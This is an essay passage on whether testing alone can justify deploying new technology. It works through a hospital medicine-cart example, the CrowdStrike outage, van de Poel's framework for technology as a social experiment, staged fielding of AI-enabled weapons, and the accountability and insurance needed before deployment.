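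A software update can be nearly as hard to take back. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing it: a stress test in March, trust in an automatic checking program, and the success of all four earlier updates of the same type. But the checking program had a bug and passed the faulty update, which made computers crash.

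CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Airlines, banks and hospitals were still dealing with the disruption days later. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own machines, and after the outage it promised to begin doing the same for this kind of update.

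The ministry would be in a similar position if it put the cart into every hospital at once. It could switch off all the carts within an hour of discovering a fault, but it could not undo the effects of the wrong drugs, and the hospitals would no longer have a medicine round to go back to. The ministry therefore cannot use the regress to justify starting with the whole country, since it could start with one ward.

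### New technology as an experiment on people

A first deployment resembles a medical trial if the first patients take a risk partly so that others can learn from it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) defines a technology as experimental when there is too little operational experience to assess its benefits and risks straightforwardly. Introducing it is then a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one. How much experience is enough depends on the effect being assessed. More than fifty years of running nuclear power stations is very little experience for judging whether waste can be stored safely for up to 10,000 years.

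The framework has sixteen conditions, which van de Poel derives from codes for research on human subjects. Several aim to prevent harm. People should first try every other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They should then monitor the technology, contain its risks, expand it gradually, and be able and willing to stop. If they cause harm, they should reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate the victims.

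Van de Poel replaces the usual requirement that benefits outweigh risks with a weaker one, that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to calculate the balance. This challenges the sufficiency argument, which assumes that someone can calculate it. The manager can at least try, because she knows what a wrong delivery is and roughly how often one happens now, but someone introducing a technology with effects that nobody has thought of could not.

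Consent is harder to obtain for a new technology than for a drug trial. A drug trial mostly endangers the people who take the drug, and the researchers can ask each of them. A new technology may endanger a whole neighbourhood, and if everyone had to consent, any one person could veto it, however much the others would benefit. The information people need to give consent may not exist either. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Because a majority could still sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, he adds that those affected should have a say in the experiment and be able to withdraw, vulnerable people should get extra protection, and the hazards and benefits should be shared fairly.

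The manager can meet most of these conditions on one ward. Staff can tell patients about the cart, and a nurse can bring medicine by hand to anyone who declines. Patients who are too ill or confused to decide can stay on the old round. Some pressure will remain, because people can't easily leave a hospital. Mollen (2023) raises a related concern about live-in laboratories, where residents are continually exposed to whatever technology researchers are testing.

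If a national launch ended the medicine round in every hospital, patients could not really withdraw. A vote in parliament might provide collective approval, but it would not give them an alternative. Van de Poel warns against getting locked into a technology, drawing on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, too much may depend on the technology for it to be easy to change. The ministry could reduce this problem by keeping the porters and the old round for a year, but it would lose part of the saving that made the cart attractive.

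If the reason for a pilot is to learn, its organisers also have a duty to make sure that they do. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that because field experiments with machine learning directly affect participants, researchers owe it to them to design and analyse the work carefully. If nobody recorded the packets that nurses caught during a month on the ward, the pilot would expose patients to a risk and waste most of the evidence.

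Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist. For example, if an epidemic left a hospital with hardly any nurses, the manager might be right to use the cart before finishing the dummy deliveries.

### Testing and gradual fielding of weapons

AI-enabled weapons are a hard case for any of these arguments. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan apply the just war tradition, moral thought about when states may go to war and how they may fight, to states that are only preparing for war. They think a state may be justified in developing such weapons to protect its people, but only if it tests them rigorously before deployment and introduces them gradually.

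On their account, testers should establish the conditions in which a weapon performs dependably, and the armed forces should use it only in those conditions. A new environment or a software update requires at least some new tests. The armed forces might first enable only a few of the weapon's functions, or let it perform only low-risk tasks unsupervised, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors. Meanwhile, they would keep testing the riskier functions. Testers should also compare the weapon with the alternatives, because a weapon that works fairly well may still do worse than a person.

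Davidovic and Regan accept that no test can fully reproduce the conditions of war, so they claim only that evaluation can justify a limited first deployment, not a full one. They also worry about what other states will do. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, which makes the same argument, explains that a state that feels threatened may rush out its own weapons without enough testing. One side's careful programme could then lead to more untested weapons overall, so the article recommends that states commit publicly to testing and share general information about their methods.

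Success at easy tasks is weaker evidence for a new automated system than for a new doctor. When a young doctor handles simple cases well, hospitals can infer something about how the doctor will handle harder ones, because they have long experience of how people learn. A program that recognises tanks may work in one climate and fail in another for reasons that nobody anticipated.

Consent and reversibility are greater problems. Civilians near a target have not agreed to the experiment, cannot withdraw from it, and may die in it. Gradual fielding limits how many of them a faulty weapon could kill, but it cannot reverse those deaths. A first deployment seems easiest to defend when a mistake cannot kill anyone by itself, such as when a ship's system only warns of incoming missiles and the crew decide independently whether to fire. Davidovic and Regan also recommend the method that Hobbs and colleagues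 proposed for spacecraft, in which a system makes decisions without carrying them out.

### An argument from trust

A different argument accepts that tests may show failure to be very unlikely, but holds that something else is missing:

1. Anyone who deploys a system without close checking asks other people to be vulnerable to it.
2. It is acceptable to ask this only if failure is unlikely enough and someone is answerable for it.
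3. Evaluation can show that failure is unlikely, but it cannot make anyone answerable.
4. So evaluation alone cannot justify deployment without close checking.

The argument applies to the national launch, where patients would depend on the cart with nobody checking, but it hardly affects the supervised ward, where the nurse reads every label.

The premise about answerability is the most open to dispute, because one could argue that a low enough failure probability is all that a patient should care about. But suppose two hospitals buy identical carts, one from an insured maker that has agreed to investigate every mistake and the other from a maker that has gone out of business. A patient who receives the wrong drug in the second hospital may have nobody to pay for his care, explain what happened or prevent it from happening again, although the mistake was no more likely. A defender of the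 sufficiency argument could count the missing compensation as additional harm, but the patient may also think that the people who put him at risk owe him an explanation, and the lack of one is hard to quantify.

Experience with a system does not establish who is responsible for its mistakes either. After a year without a mistake, the hospital may still not know who would pay for one, and may not have asked because the record was good. The hospital will learn from the first mistake whether the maker keeps its promises, but those promises need to be in place beforehand to help the patient who is harmed.

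Institutions can supplement evaluation with other safeguards from the first day, as they do for new drivers. A teenager who passed her driving test yesterday can share the road with other people despite having no record of driving alone. The test is short and examines very little of a person's judgement. According to Koopman and Wagner, authorities consider it sufficient because they have long experience of how people's abilities develop and because insurance is mandatory. Insurance could be extended to machines immediately, and Bishop and colleagues suggest that insurers could use an estimate of the chance that a fleet will have no accident in the next year. But there is no comparable experience of how a machine's judgement develops, so Koopman and Wagner argue that a driving test alone would not be enough for a self-driving car.

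*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) applies a similar idea to public trust in AI, attributing public distrust to the lack of a well-developed regulatory system that would guarantee AI's trustworthiness. In an article from Lancaster University, Knowles says that the public cannot judge individual AI systems and should not have to, but that people need to know somebody with the right skills is examining the systems and can impose penalties. If this is right, patients don't need first-hand experience of the cart to reasonably depend on it, but they do need an effective regulator.

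For the single ward, the manager could arrange most of this herself by signing a contract that makes the maker liable and naming a person who can stop the cart. A national launch would need a body with the power to stop every cart in the country. It would also need a way to combine reports, because a patient who is handed his neighbour's pills has no way of knowing that the same thing happened in forty other hospitals that week. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) connects such reporting with the consent of the governed, since people can influence a system already in use only if they can raise problems together.

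The ministry could set all this up before the first delivery, so someone can be answerable for the cart even though it has no track record. Experience still matters in judging these arrangements. A promise of compensation binds the maker from the first day, but patients can judge how much it is worth only from how the maker, its insurer and the courts have treated earlier claims.
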